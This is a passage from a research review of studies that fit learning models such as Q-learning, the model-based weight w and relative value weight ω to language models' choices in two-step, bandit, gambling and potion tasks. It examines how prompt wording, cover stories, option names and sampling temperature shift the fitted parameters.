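The first step never earns points, so a myopic learner has no reason to prefer one direction there. Q-learning's better fit suggests that Llama's first choices reflected the points that came later. The fit is still modest. Llama made 46 choices of its own in each run, or 4,600 in all. If the figures cover those choices, random guessing would score about 3,188, and the Q-learner gave Llama's actual choices a geometric mean probability of only about 0.55.

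This version of the task could hardly have told a planner from a model-free learner, so it gives little reason to think Llama is the opposite of GPT-3, even though Q-learning is a model-free method. Left always leads to the same fruit, and each final choice always earns the same points. After going left, seeing an apple and earning nine points, both kinds of learner would favour going left again. The task has no rare transitions to separate them, and Demircan and colleagues did not fit a planner to it.

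A task without rare transitions can still separate the two strategies if it has more than one starting point, as in the revised task by Kool and colleagues and a similar one in *Reinforcement Learning With Parsimonious Computation and a Forgetting Process*. The task given to Llama had only one starting point.

| | GPT-3 | CogBench | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Spaceships and treasure | Spaceships and treasure | Fruit and points, with the role of an optimal agent |
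| Runs and length | 200 runs of 20 rounds | 100 runs of 20 rounds by default | 100 runs of 30 episodes |
| Sampling temperature | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First-stage transitions | 70/30 | 70/30 | Always the same |
| Analysis | Tests on stay probability | Reward × transition coefficient | Comparison of three learners, none of them a planner |

The three studies differ in too many ways to show whether the role or the missing story made Llama learn differently. None of them fitted w. The learning rate of 0.1 for Llama is one of the Q-learner's listed settings, not an estimate of a trait.

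Demircan and colleagues mainly studied Llama's internal activity. They trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that separate this activity into features, and found one feature that had a correlation of 0.58 with the Q-learner's prediction error. When they switched it off, Llama earned fewer points and its choices looked less like Q-learning. This is stronger evidence for a learning signal than a behavioural fit alone. It doesn't settle whether Llama plans, because the planner in the hybrid model also uses prediction errors to learn the values of the second-stage options.

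### Other routes to a high score

A language model could get a high score with the spaceship prompt without the kind of planning the hybrid model describes. The simplest way is to board the ship named after the planet in the last diary entry if that entry ends in treasure, and the other ship if it ends in junk. After a trip on ship Y that lands on planet X and finds treasure, a language model following this rule would choose ship X, as a planner would. If the same trip ended in junk, it would choose ship Y again. After a common transition, it would repeat its choice if it found treasure and switch if it found junk. These choices produce a perfect reward × transition interaction, even though the rule uses no probabilities or values.

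The problem also arises outside language models. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) cites an earlier finding that, when the transition odds never change, a learner can develop a habit that looks very much like planning, in which it goes straight from the recently rewarded state to the matching first choice. The study therefore used a version of the task in which the transitions can also switch, and *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes a version that explicitly signals each reversal. If ship X began flying mostly to Y, a chooser that matched names would keep boarding the wrong ship, while a planner who knew of the change would adjust. The tests of GPT-3 and the CogBench models did not include such a reversal.

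Something simpler than planning may have contributed to GPT-3's results. In another experiment, Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3 tended to repeat options it had seen often, which they attributed partly to its training to predict the next word. In the spaceship task, a pull towards the last planet in the diary would favour staying after a common transition and switching after a rare one, whatever the reward. That would strengthen the planning pattern after treasure and weaken it after junk. The reported effect was much clearer after treasure (t = −6.16) than after junk (t = 2.33). The pull cannot be the whole explanation, because alone it would have reversed the effect after junk. Alternatively, GPT-3 may simply have responded more to treasure. Giving the ships neutral names would have been an easy check.

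Stating the transition rule leaves participants even less to work out. If they read that one option generally leads to one state, they have nothing left to learn about the structure, and a high score measures only whether they apply the rule. The spaceship prompt nearly states the rule, because the names give the usual destinations and leave out only how often exceptions occur.

The length of the runs also matters. A single run has too few rare transitions to estimate w, but 100 pooled runs contain about 570 that are followed by another choice, enough to estimate an average coefficient. Short runs may also raise the score, because the full history fits in the prompt and the language model doesn't have to remember past rounds. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* cites evidence that people rely less on model-based strategies when their working memory is overloaded. A person who could reread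 every past round before choosing might plan more too. On the other hand, the aliens' reward probabilities change little in 20 rounds, so a language model that settled on one planet early would lose little reward and show no interaction.

It is harder to assess whether a model already knows the task. The two-step task and explanations of what a planner does after a rare reward have been in the literature since 2011, so a language model may have learned that pattern from its training text. Binz and Schulz had this worry about the short written scenarios in their study. GPT-3 gave the accepted answer to the usual version of a famous puzzle about turning over cards, but chose a wrong pair when they listed the four cards in a different order. This was one reason they moved on to tasks in which a program generates each trial. Coda-Forno and colleagues likewise argue that generated trials reduce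 the risk that a model has already seen the test.

Because the rewards differ in every run, a language model can't memorise the right sequence of choices, but it could still use a strategy it has already learned. The take-a-step-back instruction might encourage this, since asking for the key concepts and principles also prompts the model to recall what is known about such problems. Larger models could score higher for the same reason, if they retain more of the literature. None of this is direct evidence that familiarity raised the scores, because neither study compared the published task with an equivalent one in an unfamiliar form. Binz and Schulz acknowledged that GPT-3 might behave differently if they modified the program that generated the tasks.

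### Two-step studies from 2025 and 2026

The models in these experiments are several generations old, and their scores don't show how current systems would perform. A limited search found no two-step experiment that changes the cover story for a general-purpose language model from 2025 or 2026 and refits w to the model's own choices.

Some recent work uses the two-step task for other purposes. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026), language models write new mathematical models of two-step choices instead of making the choices themselves. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates models of the task on human data, with a version of w that can change during play. In a study separate from their work on rigidity, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested the newer systems DeepSeek-V3.2,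 Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2 on a task with two options, where the better option switches. All three models almost always repeated a choice after a win but switched much less reliably after a loss. This task has no second stage, so it cannot provide a planning score.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, the 2025 paper that introduced Centaur, comes closest to testing the cover story. Centaur is a Llama model further trained on transcripts of human experiments. The paper's supplement contains three versions of the two-step task. The first uses spaceships named with arbitrary letters. The second uses the magic-carpet story from Feher da Silva and Hare, with 24 people and 9,702 choices, and tested whether Centaur could cope with a modified cover story. The third has no story, only states and options named with letters, and comes from 94 people. The second and third versions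 both include a description of where each first-stage option generally leads.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* scores such tests by how much probability Centaur gives to the choices people made. A good score on the carpet story means that Centaur predicted the carpet players well, but it is not a w fitted to Centaur's own play. Different people played each version, so a difference in scores between the stories could come from the players instead of the wording.

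## Adding outcome comparisons to bandit prompts

*Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) fitted a mixing weight, ω, to language models' choices in bandit tasks under two different prompts. This weight sets how much a payoff's value depends on the other payoffs in the same round rather than on its absolute size. Adding an outcome comparison to each line of the payoff history doubled the average ω, from 0.131 to 0.264. The journal version, *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025), gives slightly different estimates, 0.109 and 0.257. None of the two-step studies of language models fitted w, a different mixing weight, under two different prompts.

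### Two ways of listing the payoffs

People who have learned that one option is the better of a pair often still prefer it later, even to an option that pays more. Hayes and colleagues tested language models for the same bias. In the learning phase, options always appear in the same groups, mostly pairs, and after each choice the text shows what every option in the group paid. A transfer test then presents all possible pairs without feedback. Some of the new pairs combine the better option from a low-paying pair with the worse option from a high-paying pair.

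One of the tasks has eight slot machines in four pairs, with average payoffs of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. Given a choice between the $18 and $21 machines, a participant who has learned the absolute payoffs will choose the $21 machine, but one who has learned only which machine was better in each pair will choose the $18 machine.

The researchers adapted five such tasks from human studies and gave them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. They ran each combination of task, model and prompt 30 times, for a total of 1,200 runs. Each run had 48 to 60 learning trials and 12 to 45 transfer trials. They set the sampling temperature to 0, so the models' answers were not randomly sampled. The runs still differed in the payoffs drawn, the letters naming the machines and the order of the options.

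The two prompts differ only in how they list past payoffs. In paraphrase, one round looks like this:

| Neutral history | History with comparisons |
|---|---|
| Round 5: machine B paid $19 and machine E paid $15. | Round 5: machine B paid $19, beating machine E's $15 by $4. |

### The fitted model

The model first turns each payoff into a subjective value v:

v = (1 − ω) · absolute + ω · relative

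The absolute term rescales the payoff so that the lowest payoff seen so far in any group is 0 and the highest is 1. The relative term rescales it using only the current round's payoffs, so when two machines pay different amounts, the higher payoff counts as 1 and the lower as 0, however small the gap.

Suppose every machine pays its average and the absolute scale already runs from $15 to $36. The $18 machine has an absolute value of 3/21 = 0.143 and a relative value of 1, because it pays more than the $15 machine it is compared with. The $21 machine has an absolute value of 6/21 = 0.286 and a relative value of 0, because it pays less than the $24 machine it is compared with.

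| | Neutral, ω = 0.131 | Comparisons, ω = 0.264 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the $18 machine | 0.869 × 0.143 + 0.131 = 0.255 | 0.736 × 0.143 + 0.264 = 0.369 |
| Value of the $21 machine | 0.869 × 0.286 = 0.248 | 0.736 × 0.286 = 0.210 |
| Lead of the $18 machine | 0.007 | 0.159 |

The two machines tie at ω = 0.125, so with the neutral history, the preprint's estimate puts the $18 machine just ahead, while the journal version's estimate of 0.109 puts the $21 machine just ahead. With the comparisons, the estimates in both versions put the lower-paying machine clearly ahead.

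The rest of the model resembles the standard bandit model, with Q moving towards v after each outcome, but it has two learning rates. One is for outcomes that confirm the choice, meaning that the chosen option did better than expected or the unchosen option did worse, and the other is for outcomes that disconfirm it. With the neutral history, the average rate was 0.483 for confirming outcomes and 0.166 for disconfirming ones. If the chosen option's value is 0.5, an outcome worth 0.8 raises it by 0.145, while an outcome worth 0.2 lowers it by 0.050.

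The softmax also adds a term b for the option that the question lists first, just as the two-step model adds ρ for a repeated choice. The average b was 1.18, so a language model choosing between two options of equal value would pick the first about 76% of the time. With the average β for the transfer test, 11.3, the fitted model gives these probabilities of choosing the $18 machine over the $21 machine:

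| | Neutral | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| $18 machine listed first | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| $18 machine listed second | 0.25 | 0.65 |

For this pair, moving the $18 machine from second place to first has a larger effect than adding the comparisons. The researchers randomised the order on every trial, so the bias favours neither machine overall. Without b in the model, these order effects would have counted as noise and probably lowered the fitted β.

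### How the estimates and the choices changed

| Average over tasks and models | Neutral | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| ω | 0.131 | 0.264 |
| Learning rate, confirming outcomes | 0.483 | 0.505 |
| Learning rate, disconfirming outcomes | 0.166 | 0.182 |
| Best choices in the learning phase | 74.6% | 81.5% |
| Best choices in the transfer test | 77.1% | 73.4% |

A test across 20 combinations of task and model shows a statistically clear difference in ω between the two prompts (t(19) = 4.14, p < 0.001). But the combinations come from only four models and five tasks, so they are not fully independent, and the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value indicates.

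Adding outcome comparisons raised accuracy in the learning phase but mostly lowered it in the transfer test. In the learning phase, a model only needs to know which machine is better in its own group, and the comparisons give that information. The two open-weight models, Llama and Mixtral, gained most, while GPT-4 was already near its ceiling in four of the five tasks. The same information can mislead in the transfer test, although Llama was an exception and improved slightly.

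A more direct measure of the bias is how often the language models chose the option that had usually done better in its original group. For each task, Hayes and colleagues compared this rate with that of an ideal chooser who always picks the option with the higher average payoff.

| Task | Ideal chooser | Neutral | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins and losses of up to €1 | 62.5% | 64.3% | 77.6% |
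| 0 or 1 point | 75.0% | 73.8% | 78.7% |
| Eight machines, $15 to $36 | 62.5% | 72.1% | 92.6% |
| Pairs and triplets, $14 to $86 | 96.9% | 81.1% | 93.6% |
| Frequent small advantages, $10 to $44 | 50.0% | 57.7% | 72.1% |

The comparisons raised the rate in every task. In the task with triplets, the relatively better option is never the wrong choice, so a higher rate is an improvement. In the other four tasks, the rate with comparisons was significantly above the ideal.

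The average ω does not describe the eight-machine task well. With the comparisons, every model except GPT-4 strongly preferred the $18 machine to the $33 machine. On the simplified scale used above, that preference requires an ω above 0.42. Either ω in this task was much higher than the average, or the fitted model does not account for all of the preference.

### Confirming and disconfirming outcomes

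ω doubled when the comparisons were added, while the learning rates hardly changed. This might mean that the comparisons changed one trait and left another alone, but only if the two learning rates measure a stable tendency to favour evidence for one's own choices.

Hayes and colleagues took the two rates from *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024), which tested Claude 1.3 on slot machines at a sampling temperature of 0. When the history reported only the chosen machine's payoff, the learning rate was 0.87 for better-than-expected outcomes and 0.10 for worse-than-expected ones. When the history also reported what the other machine would have paid, the learning rate for that machine was higher for worse-than-expected outcomes. The model that fitted best in this case had one rate for outcomes that confirmed the choice and another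 for outcomes that disconfirmed it.

In another experiment, some lines of the history described "someone else" playing a machine. For Claude's own choices, the rates were 0.35 and 0.08. For the other player's choices, a single rate fitted better than two. The asymmetry therefore depended on whether the choice was presented as Claude's own, though Claude was also told that the other player's rewards did not count towards its total. The rate for good outcomes was also much lower than the 0.87 in the first experiment, which had different payoffs and a different layout. So these rates can change with the prompt and the task, even though adding comparisons barely affected them.

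The asymmetry may also come from the fitted model. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, simulated a learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and treats good and bad outcomes alike. For machines that either pay or don't, this is equivalent to a learning rate of 1/(t + 3) after t outcomes, which falls from 1/3 to 1/23 over 20 outcomes. When Godara fitted constant learning rates to the simulated choices, the rate for confirming outcomes was still higher. A learner whose rates shrink switches options less often, and a model with constant rates can reproduce this by giving less weight to evidence against the current choice.

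A language model with the full history in its prompt could behave much like this learner by averaging each machine's payoffs. The gap between the two fitted rates would then not show whether the model prefers its own choices. The same artefact may also explain why the asymmetry disappeared for the other player. The experimenters assigned that player's choices evenly between the machines, so discounting bad news about them would not reduce switching.

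Godara proposes a test for people that should also work for language models. A biased learner's values for two equally good machines drift apart, while a Bayesian learner's values both approach the true payoff rate. After the main task, the experimenter can train the participant separately on a new machine whose payoff rate lies between the biased and Bayesian predictions for an old machine, and then offer a choice between the two machines.

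The learning rates can also produce the very preference that ω is supposed to measure. In the task with 0 or 1 point, one pair of machines pays on 10% and 40% of rounds, and the other on 60% and 90%. Take a learner with ω = 0 and the average rates from the neutral prompt who always picks the better machine in each pair. The 40% machine is a chosen option, so its wins count at 0.483 and its losses at 0.166. Its average value settles where the two balance:

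0.4 × 0.483 × (1 − Q) = 0.6 × 0.166 × Q, so Q = 0.66

The 60% machine is an unchosen option, so the learner updates its value at a rate of 0.166 after wins and 0.483 after losses, and the value settles at 0.34. In the transfer test, this learner would prefer the 40% machine even though it gives relative payoffs no weight. Hayes and colleagues give this explanation for the one task in which ω was not consistently above zero. In the other tasks, models without a relative term reproduced only part of the bias.

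They also tested their fitting procedure in simulations. It picked the correct model out of eight 66% of the time, and when it failed, it nearly always chose a simpler model with the correct kind of value. This supports the conclusion that relative payoffs matter, but it doesn't show how precisely the fit recovers ω or the learning rates. The average β in the learning phase was about 20 in the preprint and 18 in the journal version, well above the range of 1 to 10 where Wilson and Collins could recover it reliably in their bandit example.

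### A base model and its hidden units

Training a language model to follow instructions could have created the bias. To check, the researchers gave the eight-machine task to Gemma 7B, a Google model trained only to predict text. It chose the relatively better option 61% of the time with the neutral history and 91% with the comparisons, so the comparisons can have this effect without instruction training. The 61% is close to the ideal chooser's 62.5%, but Gemma showed only weak signs of learning with the neutral prompt.

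Hayes and colleagues then recorded the activity of the 3,072 units in Gemma's final hidden layer just before the model named a machine. They tested whether each unit's activity varied with the difference between the two options in absolute value, in relative value, or in both.

| Units that tracked | Neutral | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value, alone or with relative value | 587 (19%) | 59 (2%) |
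| Relative value, alone or with absolute value | 117 (4%) | 2,199 (72%) |

The added text therefore changed the information inside the network as well as the fitted number. These are correlations, however. Demircan and colleagues switched off the feature they had found in Llama and saw its choices change, but the Gemma analysis includes no such intervention. Gemma also learned much better with the comparisons, so part of the contrast may arise because it had mostly not learned the task without them.

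### Whether the comparison text is a confound

The comparisons add no new facts, because the language model could subtract $15 from $19 itself. But with them in the prompt it no longer has to, and they compare machines in the same group, which favours relative value. A critic could therefore argue that the two prompts set different tasks, and that a change in ω between them is not evidence of an unstable measure.

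The objection is partly right. Accuracy and choice rates, which don't depend on any fitted model, changed along with ω, so the comparisons changed how the language models used the payoffs, and the rise in ω isn't just an estimation error. But if a sentence of arithmetic can double ω, then ω describes the language model together with the way the history is written. A researcher who had seen only one of the prompts would have no reason to suspect this.

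It is less certain that the change happens when payoffs are encoded. The fitted model assumes that relative value enters at that point and that the learner then uses the stored values in the transfer test. But a language model's prompt contains the whole history at every choice, so the model could get a high ω by favoring the machines most often listed as the winner, without forming any values. Comparing each payoff with the average for all machines, instead of with the other machine in the pair, would help to separate these explanations.

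An earlier paper, *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024), tested more prompt variations. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B played a shorter version of the eight-machine task, with 20 learning trials and the default sampling temperature. The table gives the share of runs in which each model chose the machine that paid more.

| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo, $21 over $18 | Llama, $21 over $18 | GPT-4 Turbo, $33 over $18 | Llama, $33 over $18 |
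|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral history | 17% | 50% | 90% | 87% |
| History with comparisons | 3% | 13% | 63% | 20% |
| One payoff per line, no round numbers | 87% | 50% | 100% | 87% |
| Rate feelings about both machines first | 30% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Estimate both expected payoffs first | 97% | 80% | 100% | 97% |

Asking for expected payoffs nearly removed the bias. Asking the models to rate their feelings had little effect compared with the neutral prompt, even though both instructions made them write more before choosing. The feeling ratings followed relative value. The content of the payoff estimates therefore seems to matter more than the extra text. CogBench's test of the instruction to step back did not include this comparison.

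Putting each payoff on its own line had a large effect on GPT-4 Turbo, even though it did no arithmetic for the model. This layout did make it harder to see which payoffs belonged to the same round. Llama's choices between the $18 and $21 machines did not change, so the effect of a layout can differ between models. Hayes and colleagues did not fit ω in this experiment, but GPT-4 Turbo's choice of the $21 machine ranged from 3% to 97% across the five prompts, so no single value of ω could describe its choices under all of them.

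The history in this experiment also didn't record which machines the language model had chosen, so the bias can't come from a habit of repeating earlier choices, as it might in people. If the later experiments used the same kind of history, it is hard to see how the models could have favoured evidence for their own choices, unless they worked out again what they would have chosen in each round.

### What one estimate for 30 runs hides

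In the 2025 study, Hayes and colleagues pooled the 30 runs of each combination and fitted one set of parameters to them, resetting the values at the start of each run. Pooling makes sense when each run has few informative trials, and in the eight-machine task only six of the 28 transfer choices set relative value against absolute value.

A moderate ω from a pooled fit could mean that every run gives relative payoffs a weight of about a quarter, or that a minority of runs follow relative value almost completely while the rest ignore it. Because the sampling temperature was 0, differences between runs would come from details such as the payoff sequence or the letters on the machines. If half the runs always chose the $18 machine and half always chose the $21 machine, the pooled choices would be evenly split, which could look like indifference or a low β.

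The researchers also fitted the models to 29 runs at a time and predicted the remaining one, which ranked the models in much the same order. The preferred model therefore doesn't depend on a single unusual run, but a mixture of two kinds of run could pass the same check.

The drop in β from about 18 in the learning phase to 11 in the transfer test is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Hayes and colleagues say it may be a kind of forgetting, but the prompt still contained the complete history. A pooled fit would also give a lower β if the runs agreed less with one another on the unfamiliar pairs.

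Schubert and colleagues fitted each run separately, so they could report how much the learning rates varied between runs. Individual estimates from their first experiment may be noisy because each run had only 96 choices. A hierarchical fit would be a compromise between fitting runs separately and pooling them.

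## Changing option names and cover stories in bandit tasks

The names of the options can determine how a language model plays a bandit task, even when the payoffs are easy to learn. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave language models three options with fixed average payoffs. In their main experiments the payoffs had no random variation, so trying each option once was enough to find the best. When the best option was named "Highest Reward", Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, chose it every time. When the researchers swapped the names of the best and worst options, the same model lost 79% of the reward it could lose.

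### Three options with different names

The options gave 75, 50 and 25 points, and each run lasted ten turns. On each turn, the prompt listed each option's average reward so far and how often the model had chosen it. Austin and colleagues measured regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best option, divided by the largest possible loss (500 points). A strategy that tries each option once and then always picks the best loses 25 + 50 = 75 points, a regret of 0.15. UCB1, a classical algorithm that gives extra weight to options it has tried less often, also scored 0.15. A strategy that picks one option at random and repeats it every turn would average 0.50.

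The control condition used random strings such as "f4tjo5" as names. The other names were rank labels (from "Highest Reward" to "Lowest Reward"), adjectives (such as "phenomenal", "typical" and "repulsive") and names that draw on knowledge of the world. In a farming story, the world-knowledge names were "Productive Grassland", "Rocky Hills" and "Arid Desert". In a story about recommending clothes, they named garments that did or didn't suit the weather. A third version simply described the task as a bandit problem. The table shows the regret in the two stories, averaged over ten runs per condition.

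| Model and story | Random strings | Rank labels, correct | Rank labels, swapped | Adjectives, swapped | World knowledge, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, farm | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-32B, clothing | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, farm | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, clothing | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, farm | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
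| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, clothing | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.56 |

OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, hardly explored in these stories. When the options were named with random strings, it tried an average of 1.4 options in the farm story and 1.2 in the clothing story, and its regret was close to that of an agent that always repeats its first choice. Informative names mostly determined which option it kept choosing. Qwen tried all three options in every run with random strings, so the informative names suppressed its exploration.

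Google's Gemini was much less sensitive, except to the clothing names. In one run, the user lived in a cold climate, and the best option was a tank top. The T-shirt had given a reward of 50 and the flannel shirt 25, but Gemini rejected the tank top as "objectively the worst choice" for the cold. It also went back to the flannel shirt for one turn, reasoning that a warm shirt might be better than its rewards so far suggested. Gemini also did worse with more options. With five options and swapped rank labels, its regret in the plain bandit version rose from 0.27 to 0.60.

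The comparison between models isn't entirely fair, because Qwen and OLMo could use only 150 tokens for reasoning while Gemini had no limit. Ten runs per condition is also a small sample, and the researchers say firm statistical claims would need more runs.

Following the names also may not be a mistake. If an option called "Highest Reward" pays 25 points every time, that payoff doesn't show that another option would pay 75, so a person might reasonably trust the label and stay. High regret therefore shows that the names guided the choices, but not that the models ignored what they had learned. Gemini's return to the flannel shirt is better evidence that a model did this, because Gemini had already seen another option pay more.

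### Warnings and negative payoffs

The researchers tried adding a warning to the prompt that the names might be misleading, either alone or with an instruction to explore. The table shows how each addition affected regret in the clothing story with swapped rank labels.

| Model | Neither | Warning | Warning and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
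| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

The warning alone had an uneven effect. In the farm story with swapped world-knowledge names, it raised Qwen's regret from 0.28 to 0.45. The instruction to explore helped much more. It also reduced OLMo's regret in the farm story from about 0.47 to 0.16 when the option names were random strings, so it seems to correct a general lack of exploration, whatever the names. When the names were correct, the additions usually made the results worse, because the models spent turns checking options that were as bad as their names suggested.

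Subtracting 100 points from every payoff also weakened the effect of the names. The options were then worth −25, −50 and −75 points, so the differences between them did not change. With swapped rank labels in the clothing story, Qwen's regret fell from 0.90 to 0.15 and OLMo's from 1.00 to 0.38. In a separate test, the researchers forced the first choice and varied its payoff between −2 and 2. Qwen and OLMo were much more likely to switch options after a payoff below zero. Gemini showed this effect only with the world-knowledge names in the clothing story.

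Austin and colleagues suggest that a language model's response to a reward depends on how the reward compares with a scale learned from the training text. A simple learner that starts every option's value at zero and always picks the option with the highest value would behave in much the same way. Any positive payoff puts its first pick ahead of the untried options, so it never switches. A negative payoff puts the first pick behind them, so it keeps switching until it has tried every option. Its average regret would be 0.50 with the positive payoffs and 0.15 with the negative ones, compared with 0.47 and 0.14 for OLMo with random strings as option names in the farm story.

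### Prompts that led to exploration

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models explore in-context?*, had already varied several parts of a bandit prompt together. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with two scenarios, pressing buttons and choosing advertisements. The framing was either neutral or suggestive, hinting at the need to explore. The history was either a raw list of rounds or a summary for each option. They also varied the sampling temperature and whether the model reasoned before answering.

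The only configuration that explored satisfactorily was GPT-4 with the button scenario, the suggestive framing, a summarised history, prompted reasoning and a temperature of 0. GPT-4 did not explore reliably when it reasoned over a raw history. Because the successful prompt combined several features, its success can't be credited to the story or the framing alone.

Austin and colleagues adapted this prompt for their newer models, and their standard version gave no hint to explore. With random strings as option names, Qwen and Gemini tried all three options and roughly matched UCB1. Qwen did worse when it received the raw history instead of the summary. It tried only 2.2 options in the plain bandit version, where its regret rose from 0.16 to 0.23, and 2.0 in the farm story, where its regret rose from 0.15 to 0.38. OLMo explored poorly even with the summary. These results suggest that some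 newer models need less help to explore, but the task was also easier, with only three options and no noise in the payoffs.

The form of the history also affects what a fitted learning rate can mean. A summary gives the number of choices and the average payoff but not the order of the outcomes, so a language model given only this summary can't give more weight to recent payoffs. A constant learning rate assumes that recent payoffs count more. A value of α fitted to these choices therefore wouldn't measure how strongly the model responds to recent outcomes, though one fitted to choices made from a raw history could.

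### A potion game with three stories

Other experiments found smaller effects of the cover story. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) used an alchemy game in which the player chooses one of six potions to brew and then guesses its recipe, an ordered sequence of two or four ingredients. The player learns only whether the attempt succeeded, and can choose any potion on each of 144 trials. Like a bandit task, the game involves repeated choices and learning from their outcomes, but it is not a standard bandit task.

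The researchers rewrote the game in two ways without changing its structure. In one version, the potions became acrobatic moves and the ingredients became actions such as "arch" and "tuck". The other replaced the key terms with invented words such as "dax" and "blicket". Each of five models played each version 50 times. The researchers also repeated the alchemy version at a sampling temperature of 0, except with GPT-5, whose temperature was fixed at 1. The table shows the share of trials on which the model produced the correct recipe for its chosen goal.

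| Model | Alchemy | Acrobatics | Invented words | Alchemy at T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.95 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Centaur | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.56 |

Molinaro and colleagues conclude that the story had minimal effects, with Claude as the only meaningful exception. Claude tested possible recipes in a systematic order about seven times per run in the acrobatics version, but less than once in the alchemy version. Both versions had the same structure and answer format, so the researchers doubt that errors in reading Claude's answers caused its low alchemy score. With invented words, Claude also tested recipes more systematically than in the alchemy version, but its accuracy stayed low.

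Their conclusion depends on their question, whether language models choose goals as people do. A model's behaviour can change considerably between stories and still differ from human behaviour in all of them. Gemini's accuracy fell by 0.11 from alchemy to acrobatics, which is about two and a half standard errors given the reported spread between runs, so the effect may well be real. The results support the claim that the difference between models and people is robust to changes of story, but they are weaker evidence that each model's own scores are.

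The temperature changed some scores more than the story did. Centaur's accuracy more than doubled at a temperature of 0, but probably not because it learned better. It repeated its previous goal on 99% of trials, compared with 35% at a temperature of 1. Its median accuracy was 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.50, so most runs either were almost perfect or failed almost completely. Centaur apparently settled on one potion per run and either had the right recipe or never found it. On a final test of all six potions, its accuracy was only 0.14.

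### Gambling and card-sorting prompts

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the prompts for three psychology tasks in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*. The Iowa Gambling Task is a bandit with four decks of cards, two of which pay less per card but more in the long run. In the Cambridge Gambling Task, the player knows how many boxes there are of each of two types and bets on which type hides a coin. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the player must discover a sorting rule that changes without notice.

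The main experiments presented the decks, boxes and cards as treasure chests. To create variants, the researchers moved the tasks to economic and medical settings, changed the temperature, rescaled the points and assigned personas. They tested 19 variants of each gambling task and 15 of the card-sorting task, with ten GPT-4o sessions per variant. In all 19 variants of the Iowa task, GPT-4o preferred the two better decks, especially the one with rarer penalties. In the card-sorting task, the balance between types of error also stayed the same across variants.

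Li and colleagues say that the decision patterns did not change qualitatively, but they report an exception in their supplement. In the Cambridge task, GPT-4o consistently chose the more common type of box in every variant except the economic and medical ones. Only these two variants changed the setting, so the story did matter in this task. Slower learning about payoffs can't explain the exception, because the prompt gives the odds on every round.

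The researchers fitted cognitive models to the main experiments, but for the robustness checks they compared only behaviour and reported no new parameters. Stable choices don't guarantee stable parameters, as the variant that doubles all the points illustrates. In their model of the Iowa task, a gain of x points has a utility of x^α, where α is a sensitivity to outcomes, not a learning rate. For GPT-4o, α was 0.95, so doubling the points multiplies every utility by 2^0.95 = 1.93.

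If GPT-4o made the same choices after the points doubled, and the researcher entered the doubled points into the fit, the inverse temperature would have to fall by a factor of 1.93 to give the same probabilities. In the fitted model, the inverse temperature is 3^c − 1, where c is choice consistency. The fitted c would therefore fall from 0.69 to 0.42, close to the human average of 0.41. The difference in choice consistency between GPT-4o and people would almost disappear, even though GPT-4o's choices had not changed.

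The parameter that Li and colleagues call the learning rate multiplies the old value on each round, so a higher value means the chooser retains more of the past, whereas a higher learning rate in the standard bandit model means it retains less. The average was 0.86 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for people. After five rounds, 46% of an outcome's influence would remain for GPT-4o and 18% for people.

### How a preference for a name enters the fit

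None of these studies refitted a learning model after changing the names or the story. An example shows what could happen if someone did. Suppose a language model with a learning rate of 0.2 and an inverse temperature of 3 chooses between two machines, "Phenomenal" and "Typical", which pay 0 or 1. Because of the names, it starts with a value of 0.5 for Phenomenal and 0 for Typical. Its probability of picking Phenomenal first is 1 / (1 + e^−1.5) = 0.82.

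A standard fit starts both values at zero, so it gives the first choice a probability of 0.50 for any α and β and can't explain the preference on that trial. But it can reproduce the preference on later trials. If Phenomenal gives a reward of 1, its true value rises to 0.6 and the logit for choosing it again is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. In the standard fit, the value rises from 0 to α, and the logit is β × α. To reach 1.8, the fit can raise either α from 0.2 to 0.6 or β from 3 to 9. The table shows the probability of choosing Phenomenal a second time.

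| Learner | After a payoff of 0 | After a payoff of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True learner, starting value 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Zero start, α = 0.2, β = 3 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
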